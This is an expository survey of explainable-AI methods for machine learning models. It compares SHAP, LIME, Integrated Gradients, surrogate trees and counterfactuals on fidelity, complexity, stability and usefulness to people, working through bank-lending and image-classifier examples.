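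A problem that is hard to solve exactly can still be easy to approximate, depending on what kind of error is acceptable. Sampling can estimate interventional SHAP scores to within 0.01 of their true values, even for a neural network, as long as the outputs have a limited range. An error of 0.01 hardly matters for a score of 0.3, but it is five times as large as a score of 0.002. Guaranteeing an answer within, say, 1% of the true value is harder. For the counting question, Barceló and colleagues show that an efficient method with this kind of guarantee exists for linear classifiers but, under standard assumptions, not for neural networks.

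Users can often reduce the computation by asking for less from an explanation. The bank's statement about six years of credit history takes only one run of the model to check. If the bank added that no smaller change would have worked, it would need to rule out every smaller change, which is the NP-complete version of the question for neural networks. Similarly, a company can group related features before computing SHAP scores. Combining 60 features into 12 groups reduces the number of subsets to evaluate from more than a billion billion to at most 4,096.

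Exact explanations are hard to compute for some types of model. When a program explains such a model quickly, that particular model may be an easy case. If it isn't, the program is either approximating the exact explanation or solving an easier problem, as the early version of TreeSHAP did. The documentation should state which of these applies and, if the program uses sampling, give the number of samples and the expected error.

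## What is fidelity, and does high fidelity mean an explanation is true?

Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches the behaviour of the model it explains. High fidelity shows that the two agree on the tested inputs, but not that the model works the way the explanation describes. Two explanations can both have high fidelity and still give a reader different information. Researchers also haven't agreed on how to measure fidelity, and their measures often rank the same explanations differently.

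### Fidelity and accuracy

For a surrogate that sorts inputs into classes, Zhou gives the usual definitions:

fidelity = share of test inputs on which the surrogate gives the model's answer

accuracy = share of test inputs on which the surrogate gives the correct answer

*Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* notes that a surrogate with high fidelity to an accurate model must be accurate too. A short argument shows how accurate. If the model is right and the surrogate agrees with it, the surrogate is also right. So the surrogate can be wrong only where the model is wrong or where the two disagree:

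1 − surrogate accuracy ≤ (1 − model accuracy) + (1 − fidelity)

Rearranging this gives a lower limit:

surrogate accuracy ≥ model accuracy + fidelity − 1

If a bank's model is right about 90% of applicants and a surrogate agrees with it on 95%, the surrogate's accuracy is at least 85%. It is that low only if every disagreement is on an applicant the model judged correctly, and it reaches 95% if every disagreement corrects one of the model's mistakes. All the figures must come from the same applicants, since fidelity on one group doesn't guarantee accuracy on another. For TREPAN's heart-disease tree, this lower limit was 78.6%, and the tree's actual accuracy was 81.8%.

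The limit is less useful when accuracy and fidelity are lower. If a model is 80% accurate and its surrogate has 75% fidelity, the surrogate is only guaranteed to be at least 55% accurate, which is little better than random guessing on a yes-or-no question.

Fidelity and accuracy can also conflict. Zhou imagines adding a case that the network gets wrong to the test set, then adjusting the extracted rules to handle it. Matching the network's answer lowers the rules' accuracy, while giving the correct answer lowers their fidelity. For example, if a network is wrong in 10 cases out of 100, rules that copy it perfectly have 100% fidelity and 90% accuracy. Correcting all ten mistakes would raise the rules' accuracy to 100% but lower their fidelity to 90%.

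Fidelity and accuracy conflict only where the network is wrong. Where the network is right, changing the rules to match it also makes them correct. Zhou proposes dropping fidelity when people want rules that predict well, and dropping accuracy when they want to understand the network.

### Baselines and sets of inputs

A fidelity score means little until someone compares it with a trivial surrogate's score. For example, the four-feature model returns 1 when A1 is 1 and A2 equals A3, which happens in two of its eight cases. A surrogate that always returns 0 therefore has a fidelity of 75%, although it doesn't show how the features affect the output. If a bank refused 95% of applicants, a surrogate that always predicted refusal would have a fidelity of 95%.

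Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, builds this comparison into a score:

skill = 1 − (surrogate's disagreement with the model) / (reference's disagreement with the model)

The reference is a simple predictor, such as one that always gives the same answer. A skill of 1 means perfect agreement with the model, 0 means the surrogate does no better than the reference, and a negative value means it does worse.

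A surrogate that returns the value of A1 disagrees with the model when A1 is 1 and A2 differs from A3, which is two cases out of eight. Its fidelity is 75%, and its skill is 0 if the reference always answers 0. But if A2 always equals A3 in the bank's records, the surrogate agrees with the model on every record, while the constant answer agrees on only half. The surrogate's fidelity on those records is 100%, and its skill is 1.

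Both figures are correct, but they describe different sets of inputs. A2 might be an applicant's own statement of whether they have a job, and A3 the employer's. If the two always match in past records, "the output is A1" perfectly describes how the model has treated past applicants. But it does not show that the model will reject an applicant whose employer makes a clerical error. A fidelity score should therefore come with a description of the inputs used to calculate it.

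Fidelity also depends on which form of output is compared. If a model estimates probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 for two applicants, a surrogate that outputs "yes" for both matches the model's decisions but misses the large difference between the probabilities. Burger therefore measures disagreement as the average squared difference between the model's probabilities and the surrogate's.

### Fidelity near a single input

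A surrogate for a complicated model may be able to match it only in a small region. LIME aims for this local fidelity. Given an input *x* and a model *f*, it looks for the simple model *g* that makes the following sum as small as possible:

Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² + Ω(*g*)

The sum runs over the altered copies *z* of the input. Ω(*g*) is a penalty for complexity, which in practice limits how many features the explanation can use. The weight π(*z*) is larger for copies closer to *x*:

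π(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)² / σ²)

Here *D* is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how far the neighbourhood extends. If the distance is the number of changed features and σ is 1, a copy with one change has a weight of 0.37 and a copy with two changes has a weight of 0.02. If σ is 10, the weights are 0.99 and 0.96.

The choice of σ can change which features appear important. For example, LIME could explain the four-feature model's output of 1 when every feature is 1 by making copies with some features switched to 0. If only copies with a single change counted, the best weighted sum would be A1 + A2 + A3 − 2, which makes the three features equally important. If all copies counted equally, the best weighted sum would be 0.5 × A1, which leaves out A2 and A3. The first formula matches the model exactly on the original input and on every copy with one change. But if only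 A2 and A3 are switched to 0, it gives −1, while the model still returns 1.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a model that is highly non-linear even close to the input may have no faithful linear explanation there. They suggest estimating how well the explanation fits the model on the altered copies and showing the user that estimate. LIME's usual explanations of images also can't express some behaviour. If a model labels a photograph "retro" because of its sepia tone, no list of image patches can explain the label, since the tone covers the whole image.

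They also write that global fidelity would imply local fidelity. This is true if the surrogate agrees with the model perfectly, but not if agreement is only high on average. Burger trained a small neural network on artificial data with two features and picked 50 points almost exactly on the network's boundary between two classes. Around each point, Burger fitted a surrogate to 3,000 random inputs and tested it on another 4,500. The average squared disagreement was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.109 close to the point. Only 4.3% of the test inputs were that close, so the larger errors there had little effect on the average. Measured against a constant prediction, the surrogates' skill was 0.74 overall but 0.26 near the point they were meant to explain.

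Burger's experiment on American census records shows that explanations with nearly equal fidelity can differ. Burger used LIME surrogates to explain the outputs of a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, for 250 people. One set of surrogates learned from real records similar to each person's. Others learned from the same records after Burger had shuffled some or all of the columns, which breaks the links between features such as age and occupation. On held-out records, all of the surrogates had almost the same squared disagreement with the model, between 0.0064 and 0.0066. With shuffling, however, the most important feature changed for 16% to 20% of people. Part of this is chance, because drawing a fresh sample without shuffling changed the top feature for 8%.

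LIME's standard way of making copies produced a different top feature for 90% of people. Its disagreement with the model was also higher, at 0.0172, so a fidelity test would have given some warning here. Burger cannot tell which of several differences in the sampling was responsible.

### Tests for feature attributions

A researcher can test a surrogate by comparing its outputs with the model's. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) points out that a list of feature scores has no outputs to compare. To test the scores, a researcher must first decide what they imply about the model.

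Yeh and colleagues proposed one answer in 2019, a measure called infidelity. It treats each score as a forecast of how much the output will fall for each unit by which the feature falls. In the notation of Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, it is

infidelity = average of [ φ·*I* − (*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*)) ]²

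Here *I* lists the amounts subtracted from the features, φ·*I* is the fall in output that the scores imply, and *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*) is the actual fall. Lower values are better.

Infidelity depends on which changes the researcher tries. The table gives the infidelity of three sets of scores for the four-feature model when every feature is 1. In the first set, each feature's score is the amount the output falls when that feature alone changes to 0. The other two sets are the SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores from earlier sections. All three sets give A4 a score of 0.

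| Scores for A1, A2 and A3 | Changing A1, A2 or A3 alone | Changing A2 and A3 together |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time: 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 4 |
| SHAP: 0.33, 0.21, 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| Integrated Gradients: 1, 0, 0 | 0.67 | 0 |

The two columns rank the methods in opposite orders. Changing A2 alone makes the output fall by 1, but the Integrated Gradients scores don't reflect this. Changing A2 and A3 together has no effect on the output, though the one-at-a-time scores imply that it would fall by 2. The test also puts SHAP at a slight disadvantage, because SHAP compares the input with an average case rather than with zeros.

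Deletion and insertion tests use only the order of the scores. A deletion test removes the parts of an image from most to least important and records the model's output after each step. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the parts in the same order. According to *Human-Centered Explainable AI for TinyML Edge Devices* (2026), if the explanation is good, the output should fall quickly during deletion and recover quickly during insertion.

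The main objection is that an image with parts missing may be unlike anything the model saw in training. If the output falls, the cause could be the loss of an important part or the grey patch that replaced it. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, the results also depend on the size of the pieces, what replaces them, and whether the researcher tracks the output for the predicted class or the true class. Mumuni and Mumuni report that Fake-CAM, a badly wrong heatmap, can outscore leading methods on existing measures.

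Two further tests, from DeYoung and colleagues, apply to explanations that pick out a set of features, such as the words in a review that led a model to call it positive:

comprehensiveness = output − output without the selected features

sufficiency = output − output with only the selected features

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the model relied on the selected features. Low sufficiency is good, despite the name, because it means those features alone were enough to keep the output high.

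Suppose an explanation of the four-feature model lists only A1 for the input where every feature is 1, and "removing" a feature means setting it to 0. Removing A1 changes the output to 0, and keeping only A1 leaves it at 1. The explanation therefore gets a perfect score on both tests, but it is badly incomplete, because changing A2 alone would also have reduced the output to 0. It passes the sufficiency test because that test sets both A2 and A3 to 0. If the test kept A1 and A3 at 1 and set A2 to 0, the output would be 0 and the explanation would fail.

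The two tests can also rank explanations differently. Suppose a bank's model gives an applicant a risk score of 1 because of a late payment, large debts and a short credit history. The score would be 0.5 with only the late payment and 0.8 without it. It would be 0.1 with only the debts and 0.5 without them. The late payment does better on sufficiency, because keeping only that factor lowers the score by 0.5, compared with 0.9 for the debts. The debts do better on comprehensiveness, because removing them lowers the score by 0.5, compared with 0.2 for the late payment. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders.

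ROAR, a procedure from Hooker and colleagues, addresses the problem of strange inputs by retraining the model. Researchers take the features that an explanation method ranks highest, remove them from all the data, train a new model on what is left, and measure how much accuracy drops. Because the new model is trained on images with missing parts, such images are no longer unusual inputs for it. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* reports that several attribution methods did little better than random rankings on this test.

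But retraining produces a different model, which may use different information. If A4 always equals A3 in the training data, a network might rely on A3 alone, and a good explanation would rank A3 highly. After the researchers removed A3, the new network could use A4 without losing accuracy, and A3 would wrongly appear not to have mattered. ROAR measures how much information the highly ranked features add to the rest of the data, not how much the original model relied on them. Later tests such as ROAD keep the original model and try to replace the removed values with realistic ones.

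### Outputs, process and plausibility

All of these tests compare outputs, but many people want to know how the model arrived at its answer. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives the common informal definition of faithfulness, that an explanation "reflects the model's actual reasoning", and cites an influential 2020 paper by Jacovi and Goldberg for it. Many authors use "fidelity" and "faithfulness" as synonyms. Subhash and colleagues, for example, define both as capturing the model's true decision-making process, although researchers usually measure only the model's outputs.

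The formula A1 × (1 − (A2 − A3)²), from the discussion of query-only methods, has 100% fidelity to the three-unit network. But it misdescribes how the network works, because the network never squares its inputs or multiplies them together. Perfect fidelity therefore doesn't show that an explanation is faithful to the model's process.

Conversely, a description of the process can be true but incomplete. Someone might correctly report that one unit in the network detects when A2 is 1 and A3 is 0. That description would be faithful about that unit, but nobody could work out the network's outputs from it.

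Adebayo and colleagues introduced a simple check on heatmaps in 2018. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroys what it has learned, and looked at whether the heatmaps changed. They also trained networks on data with random labels. If a heatmap looks much the same in either case, it probably reflects the photograph more than anything the network learned about it. Mumuni and Mumuni report that many of the gradient-based methods tested this way did not respond to the changes. Passing the check doesn't prove that a method is good, since a heatmap may change with the weights and still be wrong.

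A third property is plausibility. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a plausible explanation as one that seems logical and coherent to its audience, whether or not it reflects the model's reasoning. In the wolf and husky experiment, the explanation that highlighted snow was faithful but implausible. A heatmap highlighting the animal's face would have been false, though it would have looked much more sensible.

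Researchers sometimes measure plausibility when they intend to measure faithfulness. In a common test, they ask people to mark the words that justify a label, then score an explanation by how many of those words it picks out. This shows whether the explanation matches people's choices, but the model may have used other words.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, point out that looking at a heatmap can't show whether it explains the model correctly. If it highlights the background, the model may be relying on the background, or the explanation method may have failed. A sensible heatmap is just as ambiguous, because a faulty method can make a faulty model look sound. Human judgment is therefore a poor test of whether an explanation is true, though it is still the best way to tell whether the explanation helps people.

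### Do the measures agree?

Different explanation methods often give conflicting accounts of the same output, which Krishna and colleagues called the disagreement problem in 2022. Measuring fidelity may not settle which method is right. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) notes that methods can disagree even when all of them are faithful, because they calculate importance differently. It adds that some fidelity measures work so much like a particular explanation method that they mostly reward similarity to it. In the infidelity table, the one-at-a-time scores are perfect in the column that changes one feature at a time, because they were calculated the same way.

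Different fidelity measures also give conflicting results. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes work by Tomsett and colleagues in which several popular measures correlated only weakly, and the method that scored highest on one measure often scored lowest on another. It recommends using several measures and reporting where they conflict. *Human-Centered Explainable AI for TinyML Edge Devices* instead combines deletion, insertion and a related measure into one score with equal weights. A single score makes it easy to choose a method, but a reader who sees only that score can't tell whether the three measures gave similar results.

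Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, tested four fidelity measures on explanations they considered perfect. They trained decision trees on 50,000 simple images of circles, squares and crosses, then explained each output by marking the pixels the tree had tested to reach it. Because these were exactly the pixels the tree had used, a good measure should have given the explanations a perfect score.

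None of the four measures did. For three of them, a perfect score is 1. They averaged 0.79, 0.78 and 0.22 on images with black backgrounds, and 0.30, 0.49 and 0.23 on images with textured backgrounds. For the fourth, infidelity, a perfect score is 0, and scores on the black backgrounds ranged from 0 to 481. The researchers conclude that current measures are not reliable enough for real use.

The fall on textured backgrounds is good evidence of a fault, because the explanations came from the same procedure both times. It also fits the concern about strange inputs, since a black patch stands out more against a texture than against black. The imperfect scores are weaker evidence. A tree shows which pixels it tested but not how much each one contributed, so the researchers had to choose the weights. They based the weights on impurity, a measure of how mixed the outcomes are at each point in the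 tree. In the four-feature tree, the test on A2 doesn't reduce impurity, and the test on A3 that follows removes all the remaining impurity. Weights based on the reduction would give A2 a weight of 0, even though it matters exactly as much as A3. Also, the measure with the lowest scores averages how far the output falls, so an explanation of a low output can't score close to 1.

A less demanding test is whether a measure scores a true explanation above a false one. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) applies this test to explanations in words, using models edited so that the true explanation is known. Suppose a model has stored the fact that Rihanna is a singer, and for that reason answers that she is not a researcher. A good measure should score an explanation that mentions her singing above one that mentions her album sales.

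### Explanation methods against a planted truth

Other researchers test explanation methods directly, on data where they can work out the right answer. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, used computer-generated birds made of separate parts, such as a beak, wings and a tail. They trained a network to recognise 47 kinds of bird from silhouettes. They measured a part's true importance by removing it from the image and recording how far the network's output fell. They also turned the outlines into sequences of numbers and built a table of about four million rows with three features.

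Their main measure adds up the overlap between an explanation's scores and the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. They tested nine methods, though not every method on every kind of data:

| Data | Lowest similarity | Highest similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes | 0.29 (LIME) | 0.38 (DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients) |
| Sequences | 0.01 (Kernel SHAP) | 0.52 (RISE) |
| Table | 0.56 (LIME) | 0.98 (Gradient) |

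DeepLIFT and Gradient, like Integrated Gradients, trace the output back through the network to the input. RISE hides random parts of the input and measures the effect on the output.

Every method scored poorly on the silhouettes and sequences. But even when the correct explanation is known, the ranking of methods depends on the measure used. A second measure tests how well an explanation separates important areas from randomly chosen ones, and a random heatmap would score 0.5. On the silhouettes, LIME scored 0.93, the best of any method, while Integrated Gradients scored 0.51. LIME had divided each image into patches that followed the bird's outline, so it reliably found the bird but not the parts that mattered.

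The truth that explanations are scored against also depends on how researchers choose to measure it. For the table, the researchers lowered one feature by a hundredth of its range and recorded the change in output. This is nearly the definition of a gradient, which explains why the Gradient method came close to a perfect score. Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients compared each row with a row of zeros, which measures something different and partly explains their scores of 0.60 and 0.64. For the birds, removing one part at a time would miss any case where two parts were each enough for the network to recognise the bird, because the output would stay high whichever one was removed.

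There is also some evidence that fidelity scores are not mostly noise. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) compared methods for ranking a database's columns by their importance to a model. Methods that ranked the columns similarly generally got similar fidelity scores, and the one method with clearly different rankings also had clearly different scores. However, the scores could still all be wrong in the same way.

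### Faulty measures or different questions?

The study of decision trees treats disagreement as a sign that the measures are faulty and calls for better ones. Shanklin and colleagues think much of it arises because researchers haven't settled what an explanation means, which one has to know to judge whether it is accurate. A list of scores could mean that the output depends on the top features, that those features are enough to produce it, or that each score predicts the effect of changing that feature.

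One paper examines eight existing measures of fidelity and finds that each combines three decisions: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what result counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. Once someone has made these decisions, the question of whether an explanation is faithful has a definite answer. No measure is correct for every purpose, so the people who use an explanation have to justify their choice of measure.

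The worked examples largely support this view. Each set of scores in the infidelity table is right about something, and no better measure would show that one of them is the true explanation. But the view doesn't explain why a measure drops from 0.79 to 0.30 when the background changes, because the question hasn't changed. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* offers a definition that covers both problems. An attribution is faithful if it predicts the effects of a stated set of changes to within a stated margin, and if training prepared the model for inputs changed in that way. The second condition would rule out most deletion tests on ordinary image models, whose training never included pictures with holes in them.

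The choice has practical consequences under American credit law, which requires lenders to state the true principal reasons for refusing credit. Shanklin and colleagues discuss a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo that compares the refused applicant with a reference applicant whom the model would approve. It uses Shapley values to divide the difference between their scores among the features, then reports the features with the largest shares.

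For the bank formula used earlier, each share is the feature's weight times the difference between the two applicants. The refused applicant had one year of credit history, one late payment and debts of 40% of income. The model would approve both of these reference applicants:

| Reference applicant | Share due to short history | Share due to late payment | Share due to debts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six years, no late payments, debts of 30% | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
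| Three years, no late payments, debts of 20% | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

With the first reference, the main reason for the refusal is the short credit history. With the second, it is the late payment. Both answers follow exactly from the formula, so they would score equally on any test of fidelity. The official guidance on the law gives two examples of an acceptable comparison, with the average of applicants who only just passed or with the average of all applicants. A lender could therefore pick the reference that produced the reasons it preferred, unless a regulator fixed the reference in advance or required the lender to disclose it.

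## How do common explanation methods compare, and what do the five properties leave out?

No explanation method is best on all five properties, so the choice depends on who needs the explanation and what they will do with it. The properties help people rule out methods that won't run on their model or would take too long. They don't cover whether a method gives the same explanation when run twice, how certain the explanation is or whether people understand it. In experiments, people have often done little better with a model's prediction and an explanation than with the prediction alone.

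### Six methods on the five properties

| Method | Expressive power | Translucency | Portability | Algorithmic complexity | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate tree | A tree of tests for the whole model | None | Any model that accepts queries | Thousands of queries, but only once | Measurable as agreement with the model; tends to fall if the tree is kept short |
| LIME | A short weighted sum for one output | None | Any model that accepts queries | Many queries for each output | Varies from one input to the next |
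| Kernel SHAP | One score per feature for one output | None | Any model that accepts queries | Up to 2ⁿ subsets of *n* features, so usually sampled | Scores add up to the output, but may not predict the effect of a change |
| TreeSHAP | Same as Kernel SHAP | High | Trees and sums of trees | Polynomial time | Same as Kernel SHAP, without sampling error |
| Integrated Gradients | One score per feature, relative to a baseline | Moderate | Models with useful gradients | One gradient calculation per step from the baseline | Scores add up to the change from the baseline, but may not predict other changes |
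| Counterfactual | A change that would alter one output | None needed | Any model that accepts queries | One query to check a change; finding the smallest can be hard | Exact for that change, with no information about others |

Some of these entries are debatable:

- **LIME's portability.** Sokol and Flach (2019), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, point out that the official program fits a linear regression, so a classifier has to output probabilities and not just labels.
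- **The translucency of TreeSHAP and Integrated Gradients.** The entries reflect what the methods read from the model. Someone who cares about what the explanation reveals would rate both low.
- **Kernel SHAP's fidelity.** Subhash and colleagues list a definition under which an explanation is accurate if it reproduces the output for the input in question. SHAP scores always pass that test, but they can do badly on infidelity, which tests them on altered inputs.
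- **The counterfactual's expressive power.** Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, don't treat counterfactuals as a separate form. In their view, a counterfactual answers a different type of question but still takes a familiar form, such as text or an example.

### A bank explaining refusals

Suppose a bank uses a boosted-tree model and has to tell refused applicants why they were refused. It owns the model, so it doesn't benefit from a method that also works on other kinds of model. It needs reasons that are true and that stay the same if an applicant asks twice.

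A model with only three trees is enough to compare the methods. An applicant starts with 1 point, and the bank lends if the total is at least 0:

- If the credit history is shorter than three years, subtract 3. Otherwise, add 1.
- If there are three or more current loans, subtract 2. Otherwise, add 1.
- If there was a late payment in the past year, subtract 1. Otherwise, add 1.

An applicant with two years of history, three loans and no late payments has 1 − 3 − 2 + 1 = −3 points. Someone with a long history, two loans and no late payments has 4 points. With that person as the reference, TreeSHAP attributes −4 of the −7 point difference to the short history and −3 to the loans, so the short history is the main reason for the refusal.

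The applicant can't lengthen their credit history any faster, but they may be able to repay a loan. Repaying one would bring the total to 0, which is enough. A counterfactual shows them this, whereas the TreeSHAP scores don't.

Sokol and Flach likewise prefer counterfactuals about the number of loans to ones about age, which nobody can change. If repaying any one of three loans would change the decision, they expect people to find the most recent loan the most natural reason. They also warn that counterfactuals can leak a model's exact thresholds. To avoid this, the bank could write "slightly fewer loans" instead of "two loans", but the applicant would then have no clear target.

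The bank's best choice is TreeSHAP for the reasons and a counterfactual for the advice. Kernel SHAP could only estimate scores that TreeSHAP computes exactly, LIME might give different reasons on a second run, and a surrogate tree would be wrong about some applicants. The bank should choose the reference in advance and run the model on the changed application before sending the letter.

### An engineer debugging an image classifier

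Suppose an engineer wants to know why a neural network mistakes some huskies for wolves. TreeSHAP can't run on this network. A surrogate tree would probably test the brightness of individual pixels, and the smallest counterfactual might change scattered pixels by amounts too small to see, so neither would make the fault easy to recognise.

Integrated Gradients is fast enough for thousands of photographs because the engineer has access to the gradients. But if the baseline is a black image, a black pixel always scores 0, however much the network relies on it, so a husky's dark fur could barely show in the heatmap. Subhash and colleagues report that the method gave visually ambiguous heatmaps for networks trained on random labels.

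LIME is a better starting point here. It scores whole patches of the image, which is coarse but enough to separate the animal from the background. In the experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, it revealed the reliance on snow. It can miss a patch that looks much like its replacement. It also needs many queries per photograph, but this matters less if the engineer has only a few dozen mistakes to examine.

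If LIME highlights the background, the engineer can check whether the network relies on it by pasting the same husky onto grass and running the network again.

A false reason therefore wastes a few minutes of the engineer's time, but it could lead a loan applicant to repay the wrong debt. Similarly, Subhash and colleagues say that people who will act on a list of features need every item to be right, while a scientist looking for discoveries may accept some false leads to miss fewer real ones.

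### Why a total score would mislead

Someone who wanted a single ranking might score each property from 1 to 3 and add up the results:

| Method | Expressive power | Translucency | Portability | Speed | Fidelity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| TreeSHAP | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 12 |

TreeSHAP has the highest total, but the engineer can't use it. The total also counts more translucency as better, though an outside auditor who can only query the model would prefer a method that needs no access to its internals. Reversing the translucency scores gives LIME a total of 12 and TreeSHAP 10.

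Treating the properties as requirements is safer. A user can first discard methods that don't run on the model, need access the user lacks, take too long or can't give the kind of answer required. The user can then compare the fidelity of the remaining methods on their own data, using a measure that suits the purpose.

### Stability and consistency

To give the same reasons twice, the bank needs a stable explanation method. *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* defines stability as how similar a method's explanations are for similar inputs to the same model. LIME can give different explanations even for identical inputs because it uses randomly altered copies of the input.

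Sokol and Flach describe another source of randomness in LIME's explanations of tabular data. The official program sorts values into ranges, such as ages 15 to 18, and samples from these ranges. It then has to pick a random value within each sampled range to query the model. Fixing the random seed makes repeated runs agree, but a different seed might produce different explanations.

Subhash and colleagues describe a common measure from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, which is the largest value of this ratio among inputs *x′* close to *x*:

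(difference between the explanations of *x* and *x′*) / (distance between *x* and *x′*)

A low value means the explanation is stable, but a high value isn't always a fault. In the three-tree model, an applicant's history score rises from −4 to 0 on the day their credit history reaches three years. If we measure distance in years, the ratio for that day is 4 / (1/365) = 1,460. The explanation should jump, because the model's score jumps by the same amount. A stability test should count only changes in the explanation that the model's behaviour doesn't justify.

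Consistency, which compares explanations across models for the same task, is desirable only if the models work in similar ways. In the earlier case where A4 always equals A3 in the data, one network compares A2 with A3 and another compares A2 with A4. If A1, A2 and A3 are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the two kinds of SHAP give these scores when every feature is 1:

| Network | Interventional SHAP: A3, A4 | Conditional SHAP: A3, A4 |
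|---|---|---|
| Compares A2 with A3 | 0.21, 0 | 0.06, 0.06 |
| Compares A2 with A4 | 0, 0.21 | 0.06, 0.06 |

Conditional SHAP is perfectly consistent, but it hides which feature each network uses, the only difference between them. That difference would affect their outputs if A3 and A4 stopped matching. Interventional SHAP is inconsistent here because it correctly shows the difference.

Authors also use these names for different comparisons:

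| Comparison | *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* | Sokol and Flach | Nauta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model and input, repeated runs | Stability | Stability | Consistency |
| Same model, similar inputs | Stability | Consistency | Continuity |
| Same input, different models for one task | Consistency | Consistency | Consistency, chiefly when the models' outputs always match |

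A claim that a method is "consistent" therefore means little unless it comes with a description of the test.

### Certainty and comprehensibility

One of the two parts of certainty is whether the explanation reflects the model's confidence. A bank's model might estimate a 50% chance of repayment for each of two applicants, one of whom resembles thousands of past borrowers while the other resembles almost none. The estimate for the second applicant is much less reliable, but the SHAP scores don't show this difference.

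The other part is uncertainty in the explanation itself. In the earlier example where A1 and A2 are 0 and A3 is 1, the exact Shapley value of A2 is −0.04. An estimate from 100 samples has a 99% margin of error of about 0.09, so it could easily have the wrong sign. Reporting the margin would warn the reader, but Nauta and colleagues note disagreement about whether to include probabilities, since people find them hard to judge.

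*Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* describes three ways, taken from Doshi-Velez and Kim, to test comprehensibility, or how well the intended readers understand an explanation. Researchers can have the real users do their usual task, such as radiologists looking for fractures, or give laypeople a simplified task. They can also use a measure that involves no people, such as the depth of a decision tree. This works best once experiments have shown that the intended readers can follow decision trees.

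### Longer lists of properties

Sokol and Flach's fact sheets contain 36 items in five groups: functional, operational, usability, safety and validation. All five older properties have counterparts among these items, but fidelity is split into soundness (how truthful an explanation is about the model) and completeness (how well it generalises to other cases). The additional items include the intended audience, whether a person can act on the explanation and how much it leaks about the model or its data.

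Their example sheet for LIME lists weaknesses that the five properties would miss. For instance, LIME's explanations can be unstable, don't generalise beyond one input and don't tell people how much they would need to change. Developers can fill in such a sheet about their own method, so readers still need independent tests.

Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *XAI Method Properties*, combine more than 50 surveys into one taxonomy. It starts with the problem, including the task and the goal of the explanation, then covers the properties of the method and how to measure them. That order suits the bank and the engineer, whose purposes determined which properties mattered. Schwalbe and Finzel use "portability" for whether a method needs access to a model's internals, which others call translucency.

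Nauta and colleagues define twelve properties in three groups:

- **Content:** correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity, contrastivity (whether the explanation shows why the output was not something else) and covariate complexity (how hard its features and their interactions are to understand).
- **Presentation:** compactness, composition (the format and organisation) and confidence.
- **User:** context (relevance to the user's needs), coherence (agreement with what people already believe) and controllability (whether the user can influence the explanation).

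This list is longer than the older one but omits some of its properties. Nauta and colleagues leave out running time because it doesn't directly affect an explanation's quality, and they have no property for portability. Someone choosing a method would still need to know both. The newer review by Dembinsky and colleagues, which covers 362 publications, has only seven properties but includes efficiency.

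Subhash and colleagues instead reduce the twelve properties to four: robustness, fidelity, compactness and homogeneity. Homogeneity is whether explanations are equally good for different groups of people. Suppose a bank's surrogate matches the model for 97% of applicants in a group that makes up 90% of the total, but for only 70% of the rest. Its overall fidelity is about 94%, so that figure alone would not show how much less faithful the explanations are for the smaller group.

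They also find that the same name can refer to different quantities. One published measure of "completeness" checks only whether an explanation leaves out anything important, but Subhash and colleagues use the word for measures that also check whether it includes anything unimportant. An explanation that listed every feature would pass the first check but fail the second.

### How often researchers test explanations on people

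Nauta and colleagues examined 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve major conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third of the papers offered only anecdotal evidence, such as a few convincing examples, and 58% included a quantitative evaluation. Only 22% included a user study, and 23% of those studies involved experts in the relevant field, which is about 16 papers, or one in twenty of all those examined.

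The share of papers with only anecdotal evidence was falling, but the share with user studies stayed at around 20%. Many of the papers with quantitative tests measured only one property, often coherence, and a false explanation can also score well on coherence.

### Do explanations improve people's decisions?

Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who developed IME, published an early controlled experiment with 122 participants in 2013. The results suggested that the explanations improved people's understanding of a model. Later research has mostly examined whether explanations lead to better decisions, which is a harder test.

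Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined results from 27 articles about classification tasks. In comparisons involving 4,589 participants, people given AI predictions with explanations did better on average than people with no help. In comparisons involving 7,706 participants, adding explanations to the predictions improved average performance only slightly. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the true benefit may be even smaller.

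Haag found no significant difference between feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples. This suggests that an explanation's form, which expressive power describes, doesn't by itself predict how much it will help. Haag didn't compare fidelity scores, so the result doesn't show whether more faithful explanations help more. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), a review of experiments with heatmaps, similarly found that factors related to the explanations had surprisingly little effect on the results, while the AI's accuracy had a strong effect.

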